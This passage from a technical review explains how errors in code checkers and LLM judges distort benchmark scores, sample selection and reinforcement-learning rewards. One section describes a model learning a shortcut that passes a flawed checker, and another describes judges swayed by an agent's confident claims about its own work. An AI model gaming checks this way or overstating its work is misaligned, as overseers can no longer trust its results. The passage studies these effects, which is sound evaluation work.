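Fiedler found a case in which the correction pointed firmly in the wrong direction. The experiment used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so it concerns LLM judges in general rather than judges of code. On the biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

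| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

For each model, PPI++ starts with the share of correct answers in a labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers. It gives the verdicts less weight when they track the labels poorly. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

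Fiedler recommends publishing a judge's J for each model and treating a large difference as a warning, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and their J values were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Why more samples don't help a weak checker

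If a developer has a model write programs until one passes, the chance that this program is correct depends on how often the model writes correct programs, as well as on the checker's error rates. Suppose that only 10% of the samples are correct, with a = 5% and b = 20% as before. Out of 1,000 samples, the checker accepts 80 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 64% of the accepted programs are correct.

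Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes, from 12.5% with one sample to 74% with ten. But the same checker is used on every sample, so one that passes is still right only 64% of the time. Eliminating false fails would raise this figure only to 69%, while halving the false-pass rate would raise it to 78%. A false fail usually just means the developer needs another attempt.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model and at least 50 per MBPP task. They accepted programs that passed the benchmarks' original tests, then used EvalPlus's much larger test suites to check which of those were correct.

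Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates, which limited the accuracy of several of them to below GPT-4o's. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't match the strong one by drawing more samples. The models tested are old, and current ones solve these tasks easily, but the argument applies to any task that a model usually gets wrong.

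In real benchmarks, extra attempts can lower the share of passing programs that are correct. A model tends to solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found a strong effect with Llama 3.1 70B and a much weaker one with the Code Llama models.

They also gave each outcome a value: 1 for a correct program, 0 if nothing passed, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the scoring subtracted nothing for extra attempts. At that penalty, using an accepted program is worthwhile only if such programs are correct more than 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4, and the 64% in the example above is well below that. When the penalty was high enough, the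 best policy was not to use the model at all.

The experiment assumes that the original, human-written tests never reject a correct program. A developer who relies on model-written tests would have to deal with both correct programs that fail and incorrect programs that pass.

### When the verdict is a training reward

Training, unlike choosing among samples, changes which programs the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If an accepted program earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, correct programs earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a. The difference is again 1 − a − b. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, explains that errors scale the learning signal by this factor. With the checker above, the signal is a quarter weaker but still favours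 correct programs.

This holds if the errors are random, meaning that every wrong program has the same chance of passing. *Checking the Checkers* distinguishes these from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the program. A model can learn to write programs with the property that makes the checker wrongly accept them, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

A shortcut that always passes can then score higher than a correct program. The checker rejects 20% of correct programs, so a correct program scores 0.8 on average, while the shortcut scores 1. Training therefore favours the shortcut, even though false passes were rare at the start. As the model uses the shortcut more often, the false-pass rate a rises. If every wrong program used it, a would be 1 and J would be −0.2. A false-pass rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the end.

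Some experiments add random errors to a trustworthy checker. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) does this with unit tests for 10,239 Python problems, varying J from −0.1 to 1 and trying different mixes of false passes and false fails at each value. Such experiments isolate the effect of error rates, but they leave out a more serious problem, the model's search for weaknesses in a particular test.

Wrong programs also get into training data even when developers keep only the samples that pass. In the 10% example, 36% of the retained programs would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that this limits how much a weak model can gain from its own filtered output.

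A checker that is good at choosing among samples may still be a poor source of training rewards. To choose, it only has to rank the best program first, but training uses its score for every attempt. *SWE-RM* (2025) studies judges that score an agent's work without running it. It finds that two judges can be almost equally good at picking the best attempt and still give very different results in training, and that classification accuracy and calibration (how well scores match the real chance of being correct) also matter for training.

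### Combining checks

Two checkers can be combined by passing a program only if both accept it, or by passing it if at least one does. The table shows the results when each checker has a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 20%. The last column assumes that 10% of the programs are correct.

| Rule | False passes | False fails | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 5% | 20% | 64% |
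| Both must accept, independent errors | 0.25% | 36% | 97% |
| Either may accept, independent errors | 9.75% | 4% | 52% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 5% | 20% | 64% |

Requiring a program to pass both checkers suits a developer who can draw more samples, since correct programs that are rejected are easy to replace. Accepting a program that passes either checker suits a benchmark on which most programs work and the main problem is correct programs being failed. If the two checkers make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing under either rule.

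Real checkers fall between these extremes, and running the same checker twice comes close to the last row. When Hong and colleagues had AppEvalPilot retry its 114 false fails on the WebDevJudge tasks, it corrected only 20. If its errors had been independent between the two runs, it would have corrected about 67, given its overall false-fail rate of 41%.

Checkers that use different evidence should have fewer errors in common. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified. Their 32-billion-parameter model made 26 attempts at each problem and solved 64.4% of the problems at least once. They then compared three ways of picking a single patch for each problem.

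| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No choice, one attempt | 34.4% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| LLM judge | 42.8% |
| Both | 51.0% |

The tests came from the project itself and from a model trained to write new ones. For most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so many patches tied. Some tests never reproduced the bug, and others failed the correct patch. Tests that passed wrong patches and failed right ones, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, were rare but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some problems.

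The judge was a smaller model that read the patch and the full record of the agent's work, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. Its scores rarely tied, but it relied heavily on the agent's own account. In one wrong attempt, it gave most of its attention to confident statements, such as the agent's claims that it had reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases. Without the record, the judge's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on superficial cues, but the record also contains the output of commands the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence.

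The combined method keeps only the patches that the judge scores highest, then drops those that do worst on the project's existing tests. From the rest, it chooses the patch that passes the most generated tests, using the judge's score to break ties. Leaving out the generated tests lowered the result to 47.4%, and letting the tests rank every patch, without first filtering by the judge's scores, lowered it to 49.8%.

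Extra checking was also a better use of computing time than extra attempts. Going from 16 patches per problem to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing model instead raised it to 49.3%. Jain and colleagues say that a test-writing run usually takes considerably less computing time than an attempt at a patch.

Combining two checks doesn't always add information. *More with Less* (2026) applied two checks to the same 999 translations of scientific programs. The simple check compiled each program, ran it and compared its output, and the stricter one used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The stricter check rejected 117 programs (11.7% of the total) that had passed the simple one, including 31 with placeholder code, 28 with numerical errors and 25 that skipped verification. It accepted none of the programs that the simple check had rejected, so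 requiring both checks would have accepted the same programs as the stricter check alone.

Requiring both checks would therefore give the same verdicts as the stricter check alone. The paper relies on the model's verdict to call the 117 programs false positives. LLM judges often reject correct code, so some of the 117 may be correct, and agreement between the two checks on the other failures doesn't prove that those programs are wrong.

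The simple check can still save money if it runs first. With the error rates used above and 10% of programs correct, it would reject 875 of 1,000 programs, leaving only 125 for the expensive check. If passing either check is enough, the saving is much smaller, because the expensive check has to run on the 875 programs that the simple one rejected.
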